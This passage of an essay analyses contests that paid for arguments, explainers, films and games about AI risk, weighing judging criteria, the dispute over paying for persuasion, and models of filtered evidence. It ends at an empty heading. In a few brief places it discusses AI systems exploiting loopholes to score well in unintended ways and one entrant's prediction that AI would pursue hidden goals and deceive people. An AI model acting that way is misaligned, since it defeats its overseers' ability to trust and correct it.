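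One entrant dated Rutherford's "moonshine" remark to "shortly before the invention of the Atomic Bomb", although the first test came almost twelve years later. Another submitted Yudkowsky's retelling, in which Rutherford said that no one could "ever" expect to get power this way. An accurate version makes a better argument: "In 1933 Rutherford called atomic power moonshine. He was right about the method he knew, and someone soon thought of another." This is more worrying than a story about a foolish expert, because even an expert who understands every existing method can be surprised.

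The survey summary comes from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. He reported that, of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, 70% agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous, 48% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and half put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. These figures match the results published by Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey.

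The summary is true, with two qualifications. Only about a fifth of the invited researchers replied, and they had been invited for publishing at one of two major conferences, so many were not the "leading" researchers Ord described. Ord also left out the finding least helpful to his case, that more than 60% of those asked about Russell's problem thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

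The comparable survey from late 2023 had 2,778 respondents. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A sound one-liner could read, "In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher who replied put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%." This reports what researchers believe, and there is no record of past human extinctions against which to test how well they estimate such a probability.

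The claim that every AI ever built "has behaved randomly and unpredictably" and exploited loopholes whenever possible is false. A noughts-and-crosses program that searches every line of play does exactly what its author expects. The two parts of the claim also conflict, since a system that reliably finds loopholes is not behaving randomly. A defensible version would be "Developers keep finding AI systems that score well in ways nobody intended, and no known method rules this out." Replacing "every" with "keep finding" barely weakens the sentence, and a machine-learning researcher could no longer refute it with a single counterexample.

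One entrant argued that anyone who is not worried must believe either that AI progress will stop or that code will stop having bugs. This is a false dilemma. Airliners contain software with bugs, but people trust them because engineers test the systems, add backups and investigate failures. Someone could expect engineers to manage AI's bugs the same way. That person might be wrong, perhaps because a very capable system could hide its faults or because the first serious failure could be the last, but the entrant gave neither reason.

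The dilemma also places the danger in coding errors, though a program without any can still pursue the wrong goal. A sound alternative is "Software keeps having bugs and AI keeps getting more powerful, so each mistake we miss could do more harm than the last." This version loses most of the original's appeal because it no longer presents the listener with a dilemma. Each of the six corrections fits within 25 words, so the length limit is a poor excuse for the errors.

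### What has dated since 2022

Some claims overstated AI's abilities even when they were posted. One entrant wrote that computers could beat humans at chess in 2010, at Go in 2016, and at "art, writing, and truck driving" in 2022. The chess date is too late, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The claims about 2022 were false, since no computer then could match a good novelist or drive a truck everywhere a professional could. But the entrant also asked whether people were ready for 2028, and that question looks more reasonable now than it did then.

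More often, entrants underestimated how far AI would advance. Several described AI as a collection of narrow tools for recognising faces, completing sentences or playing games, and inferred that the first superhuman system would probably have a similarly simple goal. Leading models now handle text, images, computer code and advanced mathematics in one system, and developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. This training can still go wrong, but a face detector that becomes superintelligent is no longer a suitable example. One entrant explained that an AI needs 1,000 pictures of a potato to recognise one, a method that most users of today's models will never encounter.

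The comparison with genies has held up worst. Entrants warned that AI would carry out the literal words of a wish, or that what people meant would be "lost on the machine". This fairly described many game-playing programs. But current models usually understand what people mean, even when a request is badly worded, so a listener who uses one every day can easily object.

Another entry has aged better for that reason. Its writer expected AI to move from failing to understand what people want to understanding it exactly but pursuing other goals anyway, and deceiving people about this. The prediction about understanding has largely come true. Whether AI will pursue other goals and hide them still needs evidence, and is more useful to debate than whether a computer can understand a wish.

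The competition also produced an early example of AI-written warnings about AI. A commenter gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, the organisers' sample line about playing with fire and asked for more one-liners on the dangers of AI. The commenter posted nine and thought them decent. The first was "Machines that are smarter than us could easily become our masters." All nine contained the word "could", which made them hard to refute and not very informative. One was about AI creating artificial intelligence that turns against its creators, which is close to a tautology apart from the threat.

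A second commenter edited GPT-3's list, crossing out five lines about things like killer robots, cyberwarfare and mass surveillance, and rewriting the other four. The additions were mostly reasons for GPT-3's alarming conclusions. To the line about AI turning against its creators, the commenter added that this could happen if the system became able to outmanoeuvre people and find loopholes in pursuit of its mission. Today's models can write both the conclusions and the reasons, so an organiser who wanted 800 short arguments would no longer need a contest, though someone would still have to check whether the arguments were true.

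## Prizes for longer explainers, films and games

A ten-page article or a twenty-minute film has room for most of the steps in an argument that a 25-word line leaves out. Such work also takes days or months to make, so sponsors have to offer more for it. The Center for AI Safety offered a bounty for explainers in the second half of 2022, and the Future of Life Institute paid for films, comics and games in 2024 and 2025. The sponsors gave accuracy much less weight in judging the later work.

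### The bounty for explainers

The bounty ran from 4 August to 31 December 2022 and offered up to ten awards of $2,000 each. The Center for AI Safety expected most winners to take less than 30 minutes to read, watch or hear. It accepted articles, forum posts, videos, podcasts and infographics, and promised a nominal prize to anyone who pointed out a winning work that it had missed. Forum writers could enter by tagging a post. LessWrong's page for the tag, *AI Safety Public Materials*, describes such posts as "optimized for conveying information on AI Risk" to outsiders, a definition that does not mention persuasion.

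The Center listed as models a 2014 executive summary of AI risk, Robert Miles's YouTube channel about AI safety, and a 2020 article on why people should take the threat seriously. It noted that these works were not always consistent with each other and that it did not agree with everything in them. It also named subjects it particularly wanted people to cover. Power-seeking, weaponised AI and value lock-in had already appeared in the call for short arguments, but others would be hard to explain in one line. One was "enfeeblement", in which people hand so much work to machines that they can no longer run things without them. Another was the possibility that persuasive AI would make people worse at telling what is true.

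One reader considered explaining the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, because popular introductions tended to skip it. Without it, sceptics can easily reply that a really intelligent machine would know better than to harm people. An explainer on this point alone could have helped even someone who had read a good general introduction.

The Center wrote that it would not pay for work it believed was "false or misleading", but that it did not expect to agree with every claim in the winning pieces. A judge can hold both positions by treating a forecast as a matter of opinion and a misreported survey as an error. But the Center alone decided what was misleading, and its staff would probably notice understatements of the risk more readily than overstatements.

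The Center chose among accurate pieces by their usefulness. An organiser explained on the EA Forum that winners had to meet a high standard, roughly that the Center would want to use them for outreach. One forum member advised entrants to summarise the Center's recommended works in bullet points, and an organiser replied that the Center did not just want rephrasings of earlier pieces. The forum member then explained that the point of summarising was to find the framing that would most reliably win over different kinds of influential people. Someone who works this way may still write an accurate explainer, but the rule against misleading work then matters a good deal.

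The Center judged entries as they arrived and could make an award at any time, so writers who finished early did not have to wait until January for their money. But a judge who receives a fairly good piece in September has to guess whether ten better ones will come by December. Judges who set the standard too high leave some of the money unspent, and those who set it too low run out before the slowest and perhaps most careful writers finish.

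Readers also raised practical objections. One estimated that an outstanding piece could take more than 100 hours, so even a winner might earn less than $20 an hour. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the expected pay for 100 hours is about $7 an hour. The same reader suggested larger awards, because a few outstanding pieces might produce most of the benefit. A flat award also gives writers no reason to keep improving a piece that is already good enough to win.

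Another reader asked where the pieces would appear, noting that an explainer for the news site Vox, a Brookings Institution report, an academic paper and a PDF attached to an email would all need different writing. An organiser replied that the Center might help to publish some pieces but didn't guarantee it. They expected the best pieces to suit either clever people who knew nothing about machine learning or researchers in the field, and thought more specialised versions could come later. Writers addressing ministers or chief executives therefore got little guidance, although the Center had listed both groups as audiences in the spring.

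A third reader, a non-expert, offered to write with someone who knew the field but had no time, reasoning that a newcomer can tell what other newcomers will not understand. The Center offered on its interest form to connect people in this way. Such a pairing might improve accuracy more than any rule about misleading work, because the expert would see the mistakes first.

FTX's collapse led to a change in the terms and conditions. In one copy, employees of FTX cannot win and FTX accepts no liability for damages, while the EA Forum copy names the Center instead of FTX in both places. An organiser told a reader on the Forum that the Center had been making awards throughout and would publish the results in January. Someone later asked whether the results were out or ever would be, but nobody answered, and the Center does not appear to have published a list of winners. Outsiders therefore cannot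 tell which works won, how many of the ten awards the Center made, or what it rejected as misleading. "AI Safety Executive Summary", a post from September 2022, linked to the announcement and fits the first category of work that the Center asked for, but this does not show that it won.

### Two narrower contests in 2022

In spring 2022 Aris Richardson called on students to enter an AI Safety Distillation Contest. A distillation restates a difficult piece of research so that more people can follow it. A judge can check a distillation against the original, but it is much harder to check an explainer that weighs many sources against each other. However, a faithful distillation repeats any errors in the original. The Center distinguished its bounty from this contest by asking for broader, less detailed work.

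Rational Animations, a YouTube animation channel, held a contest for scripts later that year. Entrants could watch the channel's earlier videos to get a rough idea of who the viewers were, how long they would watch and how much they already knew, all of which entrants for the bounty had to guess.

### Superintelligence Imagined

The Future of Life Institute accepted entries in any medium, from people of any age, between 31 May and 31 August 2024, and received more than 180. It had offered five prizes of $10,000, but one film impressed it so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000. The reader who complained about the explainer bounty had wanted a similar arrangement, with much more money for an outstanding piece. But the institute added the grand prize after seeing the entries, so the extra money cannot have encouraged anyone to work harder. Seven more works received honourable mentions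 without prize money.

The judges used three criteria: how effectively a work conveyed the risks to its intended audience, how scientifically accurate and plausible it was, and how easily it could reach many people. The institute called effectiveness the most important and warned that entries weak in it were "very unlikely to succeed". It gave no such warning about accuracy, whereas under the rules of the explainer bounty an inaccurate piece could not win however useful it was.

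The order of the criteria matters when two entries are close. For example, judges might give a film 9 out of 10 for effectiveness, 5 for accuracy and 8 for access, and a graphic novel 7, 9 and 7. With equal weights, the graphic novel would win by 23 points to 22. If effectiveness counted double, the film would win by 31 to 30. The institute did not publish its weights or scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the order changed any result.

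The institute wanted accuracy because it thought accurate works would be more effective, telling entrants that an unrealistic work "is unlikely to motivate an audience to take the issue seriously". That is true of errors the audience notices, but newcomers to a subject miss most errors, and a convincing mistake may still motivate them. To help entrants get things right, the institute linked to introductions and research. It also linked to arguments against the risk and suggested that entrants answer them if their audience might be sceptical, though the contest's question left little room for an entrant who found one of those arguments convincing.

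Entrants could meet the accuracy criterion either by staying consistent with the science of AI or by describing a scenario that was plausible in the real world. Fiction writers need the second option, because the events in a story set in 2052 haven't happened yet. But a plausible scenario could be the most likely outcome or a one-in-a-thousand chance, and people watching a film rarely learn how likely its scenario is.

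The nine judges came mostly from communications, design, policy and ethics. They included the institute's communications director, the head of compliance for Google's hardware division, and a consultant who had led the media strategy for Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. Their published biographies mention no technical research on advanced AI. The panel was well qualified to judge whether a film would hold an audience, but probably less able to spot a subtle technical error. Before the deadline, FAD Magazine had called Anthony Aguirre a judge, but he is not among the nine.

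### What won, and what the judges praised

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, which won the grand prize, is set in the writers' room of a television series. The team has to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of the next season, and a newcomer with a PhD in machine learning helps the others work out how and why such a system would act against people. The setting gives the characters a practical reason to raise objections, because viewers won't believe in a villain that has no motive or that somebody could unplug. It also biases the discussion a little, because writers who need a threat can't use the conclusion that the system would probably be harmless.

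Eddy Altmann, the chief technology officer of the design nonprofit Creative Conscience, praised the film's balance of entertainment and information, its range of perspectives and its production quality. Sofia Pires, a judge with a background in brand strategy, called the script amazing. Pires liked the film's chess version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a system told to make paperclips uses up everything, including people, to make more. Pires also praised the film's account of how tools like ChatGPT could develop into superintelligence. Sceptics dispute that step more than most, but neither judge discussed in their published comment whether the film gets it right.

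The YouTuber Dr Waku won $10,000 for a video built around an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Dr Waku thinks Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. Winners have an obvious reason to praise a contest, but this is still rare direct testimony that a work would not exist without a prize. Elise Racine, a researcher on AI governance and founder of an activist art collective, called the video scientifically accurate and said that Bengio made it more credible. Altmann found it very informative but thought a series of short videos would be much more effective. An editor making short clips from the interview would need to take care to keep the qualifications, which are usually the easiest part to cut.

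*ZARA MARS*, another $10,000 winner, is a graphic novel by Marcus Eriksen, Vanessa Morrow and Alberto Hidalgo. On a nine-month journey home from Mars in 2052, a captain and the ship's superintelligent, sentient AI discuss whether a superintelligence can share human values, what happens if it goes rogue and whether it might be benevolent. Alexis Harrell, who teaches AI governance, judged the book's predictions "relatively accurate", adding that "since it is a comic book, sensationalism is expected". This is fair to adults who know the conventions of comics, but the creators also wrote a discussion guide for schools and colleges, where students may reasonably take the book as teaching material.

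The other winners were a set of magazine covers from the future, a video with LEGO animation for young viewers, and Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, a story about a plan that nobody is allowed to question. Harrell liked that the audience never learns what the plan is. That may be good storytelling, but it gives the audience nothing to check. Each magazine cover came with a description and works cited. Emily Schwartz, the consultant who had worked with Haugen, imagined showing the covers in large displays or as social media posts, where the works cited would probably be left out.

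The institute published two extracts from the judges' comments on each of the thirteen works it honoured. The judges clearly assess accuracy or plausibility in only about six of the 26 extracts, and only three of those six concern a work that won money. They point out no factual errors. The institute chose the extracts for a page celebrating the contest, and the judges may have said more about accuracy in comments it left out. Still, the extracts are the best evidence of what the judges rewarded, and they are mostly about clarity, craft and whether people would keep watching.

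About as many comments are complaints that a work is too long or takes too much of people's time, and almost none of those works won a prize. Altmann struggled to stay engaged with the *Lethal Intelligence Guide*, an 80-minute animated film that gave a comprehensive introduction to existential risk. Justin Liang, the Google compliance head, wrote that a 34-minute film had lost points for accessibility because of its length and would have worked at 10 to 15 minutes. The contest had no length limit, but entrants who took the time to set out a complete argument seem to have hurt their chances.

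Balance did earn some praise. *Beyond Control*, a short story with footnotes, received an honourable mention, and Liang commended its even-handed debate about harms and benefits. Beatrice Erkers, the director of Existential Hope, loved that it was "not all doomy".

Liang enjoyed *Ctrl+Cmd*, a management game in which the player runs an AI company, but found that nearly every technical advance seemed to reduce the score for benefit to humanity, and could not see why. This is a particular danger with games because players have to infer the rules from what happens, whereas a viewer who doubts a line in a film can look it up. Someone who keeps losing points for technical progress may come to believe it is harmful without having seen any argument for that view.

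### Keep The Future Human

Games did much better in the institute's 2025 contest, which asked for digital works about Aguirre's essay on halting AGI. The contest accepted entries from 1 to 30 November. According to the Future of Life Institute's end-of-December newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), it received more than 300 entries and awarded 24 prizes. There were five grand prizes, ten runners-up and nine special prizes, although the rules had mentioned at most five special prizes. At the advertised rates of $10,000, $5,000 and $2,500 respectively, they would total $122,500. The institute gave the total only as over $100,000.

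Three of the five grand prizes went to games:

- *The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a board game for two players who work together to contain an AGI. They have to discover four "Solutions" before six "Consequences" occur.
- *The Alignment Game*, by Radina Kraeva, puts the player in charge of AI policy for seven decisions, on matters such as limits on computing power, legal liability and international cooperation.
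- *The Choice Before Us*, by Nick Shapiro, gives the player an AI start-up whose products bring great benefits but move steadily closer to AGI.

The other two were *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a 3D animation by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder, and *The Button*, a short story by Vaibhav Jain. The story follows an alignment researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that the company will win the race to AGI. The newsletter called the researcher's perspective the most overlooked in the debate. It was getting much more attention by the following autumn, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

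The designer of a policy game must decide what each policy would do. Even if Kraeva's game offered only two options at each of its seven decisions, players could take 128 routes to its six endings. Somebody had to decide which ending each route leads to, although experts disagree about the effects of nearly every policy involved. The board game rests on an even larger assumption, that there are four solutions and that they work. This is acceptable in a game, because players need a way to win, but it turns a contested proposal into a rule of the game.

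The Keep The Future Human organisers told entrants that Aguirre and colleagues at the institute would assess how well a work engaged with the essay and served the contest's aims, how well it was made, and how easily people could find and enjoy it. Those aims included spreading the essay's ideas. Accuracy was not a separate criterion. The organisers recommended setting aside two to three hours to read the essay first.

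This is partly defensible, because an entrant who faithfully represents a carefully argued essay will be about as accurate as the essay, and its author is well placed to notice a misreading. But fidelity protects the audience only where the essay is right. Suppose an entrant came to think that one of the essay's proposals would fail, and made a game in which it failed. The game might engage with the essay more seriously than a straightforward summary, but it would do less to further the essay's ideas. The entrant would also be submitting it to the person who wrote the proposal, so most people who wanted $10,000 would make a different game.

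The organisers judged the title, description and thumbnail along with the work. This was realistic, since people use these to decide whether to click. But it also gave the maker of a sober film a reason to choose an alarming title, and the criteria included no direct reason to mark such a title down.

Entrants could apply for a promotion grant by submitting a plan that named an audience, a channel and a way to spend the money. The organisers sensibly advised them to choose a specific audience because a broad one is harder to reach. This was rather different from the 2024 brief, in which the institute had asked for works that could spread widely and be enjoyed in many contexts.

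They also gave a $30 gift voucher for each person someone referred who completed a "sincere" entry. The organisers said that newcomers to the subject were welcome, and the vouchers may have brought in people who never read LessWrong or the EA Forum. Such entrants know the intended audience better than forum members do, but they are less likely to notice when a work claims more than the evidence supports.

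### Hopeful visions and the criteria compared

Two prizes in 2026 rewarded hopeful work instead. Existential Hope drew up a shortlist for its meme prize and let a community vote decide the result. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* called for three-minute films or trailers about a "compelling, hopeful" future, for a much larger competition. The winner, *The Gifted*, beat more than 2,500 entries to $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million in production funding, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026). The combined award was about twelve times what the four main contests on AI risk had offered in total. In the film, a boy recreates his late mother's voice in code, and something emerges from it across the town's networks and quietly cares for everyone. With a different tone, the same story could be the first act of a film about losing control of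 AI.

The table compares what the organisers asked for and who chose the winners. XPRIZE (2026) named the four judges of the film competition, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the novelist Neal Stephenson.

| Contest | What counted most | Place of accuracy | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Arguments Competition, 2022 | Effectiveness with a stated audience, together with soundness | Part of the main test, with a ban on misleading arguments | 29 volunteers, then Center staff |
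| Bounty for explainers, 2022 | Usefulness for outreach to newcomers | A condition of winning | Center for AI Safety |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Effectiveness in conveying the risks | A separate criterion, less important than effectiveness | Nine judges, mostly from communications, design, policy and ethics |
| Keep The Future Human, 2025 | Engagement with the essay and service to its aims | No separate criterion | The essay's author and colleagues |
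| Existential Hope Meme Prize, 2026 | Four criteria in no stated order | Half of one criterion, shared with optimism | Staff shortlist, then a community vote |
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | A compelling, hopeful vision | Not mentioned in the launch announcement | A partner's review, then a panel including four named judges |

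## The objection that paying for persuasion distorts communication

The dispute about the 2022 competition began in the LessWrong thread where people posted their entries. A forum member whom others called John complained that the project sounded "epistemically absolutely awful", meaning a bad way to help people work out what is true. He objected that the organisers were paying for arguments designed to be convincing "rather than true", and that nobody could win by arguing that AI risk is no big deal. He thought the request for one-liners made this worse.

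John granted from the start that the contest might be worth running, and mainly disliked seeing it on LessWrong. In a follow-up, John explained that when something useful has a real downside, it often makes sense to complain about it and then let it go ahead. A mild stigma discourages people from paying for persuasion lightly without stopping them when the case is clear. John was not sure the case was clear here. Asking for fast, memorable communication instead might have kept most of the benefit, though John was not sure of that either.

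LessWrong keeps its front page for posts that are broadly relevant, are not about recent events, and try to "explain not persuade". Earlier writing contests had appeared there, and a moderator had put this one there too without thinking much about its effect on reasoning. After John's comment, a moderator who posts as Raemon moved the announcement to the less prominent section for personal blog posts, and the first moderator agreed. The rule against persuasion did not quite fit, since the announcement asked other people to persuade rather than trying to persuade readers itself, but the moderators thought the principle applied.

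Someone asked whether they wanted the contest to get less attention, and the answer was no, the move just followed the usual policy. John also saw the move as a standard penalty for bad epistemics, which people could accept if their project was worthwhile anyway. The penalty was fairly small, since the competition still received more than 800 entries.

### The replies and the rejoinders

Hough answered the complaint about truth by pointing out that arguments had to be sound as well as effective. Judged by the published rules alone, this is a good answer.

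The contest was still open only to arguments for one conclusion. When a commenter named Jacob suggested paying for both sides, Hough, speaking personally and not for the group, doubted that good discussion requires symmetry, especially in a community whose opinions are already skewed. Hough was more worried about misleading arguments going unchallenged. Hough thought the prizes should reflect an argument's value for outreach, because the organisers were planning outreach and not a debate among forum members about whether AI risk was real.

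Hough was right that equal space for two positions can misrepresent the evidence when one is much better supported. But the forum's skewed opinions are a poor reason for leaving out the other side, because the winning lines were meant for officials and executives, who would hear them without seeing the 518 comments underneath.

Another commenter defended one-sidedness more bluntly, saying that the contest aimed to spread the truth, not to produce it, and was about "communicating a conclusion well". Organisations often run contests like this. A health ministry that holds a poster competition about washing hands does not also reward posters against it. However, the comparison works only to the extent that the conclusion is settled, and informed people still reject several steps of the argument for x-risk. A catchy line can also spread a stronger conclusion than its sponsor has reached. An organisation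 may be confident only that the risk deserves attention, while its audience comes away thinking that disaster is likely.

One reader suggested that the post would be less off-putting if people saw it as practising a "dark art", which on LessWrong means a method of persuasion that works whether or not the claim is true. Another agreed that it would help if everyone saw it that way but, judging by Hough's comment, did not think the organisers did. It is hard to defend the contest both as public relations and as a search for sound arguments, because sound arguments would not need to be excused as public relations, and the rule about soundness would have failed if the winning arguments were merely that.

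A defender pointed out that most movements have people working full time on slogans and persuasive wording, and that this one was unusual only in doing so openly. A critic answered that the same reasoning would excuse anything movements commonly do, including driving out dissidents. The critic doubted that this particular contest did much harm, and worried more that the community might come to rely mainly on such methods. The critic also thought people would have reacted differently to a contest to convince forum members that doom was more likely and closer. That is probably true, and it is awkward for the forum because outsiders are less able to spot a bad argument about AI and so need the higher standard more.

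The 2022 contest deserves some credit for its openness. Its rejected entries are public, and so is a long argument about whether it should have been held. An advertising agency does not publish such things. Anyone who hears one of the contest's lines in a speech can look up where it came from and read the complaints.

The most emotional defence appealed to urgency. One commenter argued that if the world is literally ending and preventing this requires political persuasion, then the rational thing is to hold the contest, because careful reasoning has failed to persuade people and ordinary persuasion has a far better record. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years should find this fairly compelling. But ordinary persuasion has that record partly because it has worked so well for bad causes, and a group that is wrong about an emergency can make the same argument just as sincerely.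 Mistakes also do more damage when time is short, since a minister who repeats a false claim about AI and has to withdraw it may avoid the subject for years.

Another commenter asked John how anyone could grade "fast, effective communication". Persuasion is easier to grade, because an organiser can ask people how seriously they take AI risk, on a five-point scale, before and after seeing an argument. Someone replied that the organisers could instead test whether listeners could answer multiple-choice questions the way a person worried about AI would. A listener could pass this test and remain unconvinced, so entrants would gain nothing by exaggerating. The commenter saw that people might lose interest before they understood that much, and suggested judging short arguments by whether listeners went on to read more. If the arguments were wrong, the listeners would at worst have wasted some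 time.

Either test would have reduced the conflict between persuasion and explanation. Paying 50 people a dollar each per entry to assess all 800 entries would have cost $40,000, twice the prize money. Testing only 80 finalists would have cost $4,000.

### What selection does to soundness

How much damage a contest does by rewarding persuasiveness depends partly on how the judges choose winners. In a simple model, every entry has one score for persuasiveness and another for soundness, meaning how close the argument comes to being sound. Both scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an entry that scores 1 beats about 84% of the others. If the judges pick the top tenth on one score, the winners average 1.755 on that score.

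If the judges look only at persuasiveness, the winners' average soundness is 1.755 × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between persuasiveness and soundness scores. With no correlation, the average is 0, so the winners are as sound on average as the entries overall. If more persuasive entries tend to be less sound, with a correlation of −0.3, the winners' average falls to about −0.53. If the judges weight both scores equally, the average is much higher, at 1.755 × √((1 + *r*)/2). The table gives the average for each case.

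| How the judges choose | *r* = −0.3 | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On persuasiveness alone | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| On both equally | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| On both equally, but a persuasive entry seems sounder than it is | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.02 |

John's complaint describes the top row, while the organisers' announced standard is closer to the middle one. If persuasiveness and soundness are uncorrelated, judges who look only at persuasiveness would give 40 of 80 winning places to entries of below-average soundness. Weighting the two equally would reduce this to about four places, but the winners' average persuasiveness would fall from 1.755 to 1.24.

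Judges can't observe soundness directly, however. In the bottom row, their impression of an entry's soundness depends equally on its real soundness and its persuasiveness. They think they are weighting the two qualities equally, but they partly count persuasiveness twice, so the winners' soundness falls from 1.24 to 0.67 even with no correlation.

There is some evidence that people mistake pleasing wording for accuracy in short sayings. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, found that people rated rhyming aphorisms as more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning. The effect shrank when the researchers told people to separate the wording from the content. A contest organiser could give judges the same instruction at no cost.

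Hough's reply to John implied that soundness was instead a minimum requirement. Suppose the judges discard the less sound half of the entries and then choose the most persuasive fifth of the rest. If soundness and persuasiveness are uncorrelated, the winners average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean for soundness and 1.40 for persuasiveness. No winner is below average in soundness, but the group is less sound than it would be under equal weights. If the judges keep only the soundest quarter and choose the most persuasive 40% of those, the averages become 1.27 and 0.97. The balance therefore depends heavily on how high the minimum is, and the organisers never published one.

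Nobody has measured the correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy in a contest of this kind. It could be negative, because qualifications make a line duller and a writer who doesn't mind being wrong has more lines to choose from. But it could be positive if the audience notices mistakes, as machine-learning researchers often would when reading about their own work. The correlation is probably lower for a general audience, which would make the later contests for mass audiences riskier in this respect than the one John complained about.

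The winning entries alone are a poor guide to the correlation between catchiness and care. When judges choose on the sum of two scores, an entry that is weak on one has to be very strong on the other to win. If the scores are uncorrelated among all the entries, their correlation among the top tenth is about −0.71. A critic who read only the winners could correctly notice that the catchiest were the least careful, and wrongly conclude that catchy arguments are generally less careful. The critic would need to see the losing entries as well to discover the mistake.

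### What a prize does to the writing

The entries are fixed in the model, but prizes also change what people write. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a version of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured parts draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

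A judge can tell in seconds that a line is memorable, but may need an hour to find out that it relies on a misreported survey. An entrant with a spare hour therefore has more to gain from improving the wording than from checking the survey. If this incentive lowered the soundness of every entry by half a standard deviation, the winners' average soundness under equal weights would be 0.74 on the original scale instead of 1.24. The judges wouldn't notice the decline, because they compare entries only with each other.

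In 2022 the money probably had little effect. The average entry could expect to win only about $25, and many entrants cared about AI risk and posted where knowledgeable readers could embarrass them. The requests for sources also gave entrants a little more reason to check their claims. The wording of the call may have mattered more than the prizes, because people asked for "resounding" points will write differently from people asked to explain something, even without pay. The Future of Life Institute's later prizes of $10,000 and more were large enough to influence weeks or months of work, so their criteria mattered more.

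### One compelling argument out of 800

One defender argued that because the rules banned deceptive entries, convincing people with the winners would be "a pure epistemic gain". But someone can mislead people using only true statements by choosing which ones to pass on. Evidence that someone has selected according to the conclusion it supports is called filtered evidence.

Yudkowsky described the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A salesman wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer has to consider why he mentioned the stamp and what he may have left out, rather than respond as if they had come across it by chance.

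A contest filters evidence in a similar way. Suppose that 5% of the arguments people write for a true claim sound compelling, but only 1% of the arguments they write for a false claim do. Someone who picks an argument at random and finds it compelling has evidence for the claim, because that result is five times as likely if the claim is true. If they started with a probability of 50%, they should now raise it to about 83%.

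Now suppose that an organiser collects 800 arguments and shows people a compelling one. If the claim is true, the chance of finding at least one is almost exactly 100%. If it is false, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 99.97%. Because the organiser could nearly always find a compelling argument either way, seeing one is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Someone who thought the claim was 50% likely should still think it is about 50% likely, even though the argument sounds as good as it would if they had come across it by chance.

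More entries give an organiser better material, but they also make a compelling argument weaker evidence that the claim is true. With ten entries, the organiser is about 4.2 times as likely to find a compelling argument if the claim is true as if it is false. The ratio falls to about 2.6 with 40 entries and about 1.6 with 100.

The audience could recover most of the lost information if the organiser published every entry. Under these assumptions, a true claim should produce about 40 compelling arguments out of 800 and a false one about eight, so more than 20 would be evidence for the claim and fewer than 20 would be evidence against it. The entries would be much weaker evidence than 800 separate tests, because entrants copied and adapted each other's lines and quoted the same few authors. Still, the public thread let readers see many losing entries, unlike a contest that publishes only its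 winners. This doesn't help an official who hears a single line in a meeting unless somebody reads the thread.

People can also check the argument itself. If its premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, it doesn't matter whether the writer found it on the first attempt or the eight-hundredth. A compelling argument for a false claim must have a false premise or a faulty inference, and a reader who finds the flaw can reject it.

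The checking has to be good, though. If readers miss one flaw in ten, about 0.1% of arguments for a false claim will sound compelling and survive the check, so there is a 55% chance that at least one of 800 will. If readers miss only one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 8%. If a true claim is almost certain to produce a surviving argument, then finding one is less than twice as likely for a true claim as for a false one with the weaker check, and about 13 times as likely with the stronger one.

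Checking an argument's premises helps least when they concern systems that nobody has built or rely on expert opinion. It's easy to confirm that an expert holds an opinion, but that doesn't prove the conclusion, and the entrant may have picked the most alarming expert. For evidence like this, the audience still needs to know what the entrant left out.

Scott Alexander's *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017) is the best-known argument for preferring methods that favour the truth. He calls reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while rhetoric and violence are symmetric because they work equally well for everyone. In the example above, arguments are asymmetric because compelling ones are five times as common for a true claim as for a false one. If slogans are equally easy to write for true and false claims, the ratio is 1, and even a slogan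 chosen at random is no evidence of whether the claim is true.

This makes John's complaint about one-liners stronger than it might seem. A line that leaves most of its premises unstated is harder to check, so brevity may make arguments a more symmetric weapon. But this isn't inevitable, since a short line can report a checkable fact, and several inaccurate entries could have been corrected within 25 words.

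Even an audience that understands the filter is not completely protected. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow imagined a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and faces a rational judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but has to report the result truthfully. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions, but one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones would lead to 60. The judge knows how the investigation works and correctly concludes that each implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is enough to convict.

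The prosecutor tells no lies and the judge reasons correctly, but half of the convicted people are innocent. A ban on misleading statements would not prevent this. A contest organiser has more freedom than the prosecutor, who must report an investigation even if it goes badly. The organiser can leave out unhelpful material without saying so. But the prosecutor can't raise the judge's average estimate of guilt, which stays at 30% across all the defendants. An audience that reasons well and knows how a contest works is similarly hard to mislead on average. The danger is greater for people who don't know that the argument they are hearing came from a contest.

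### Evidence of a trade-off

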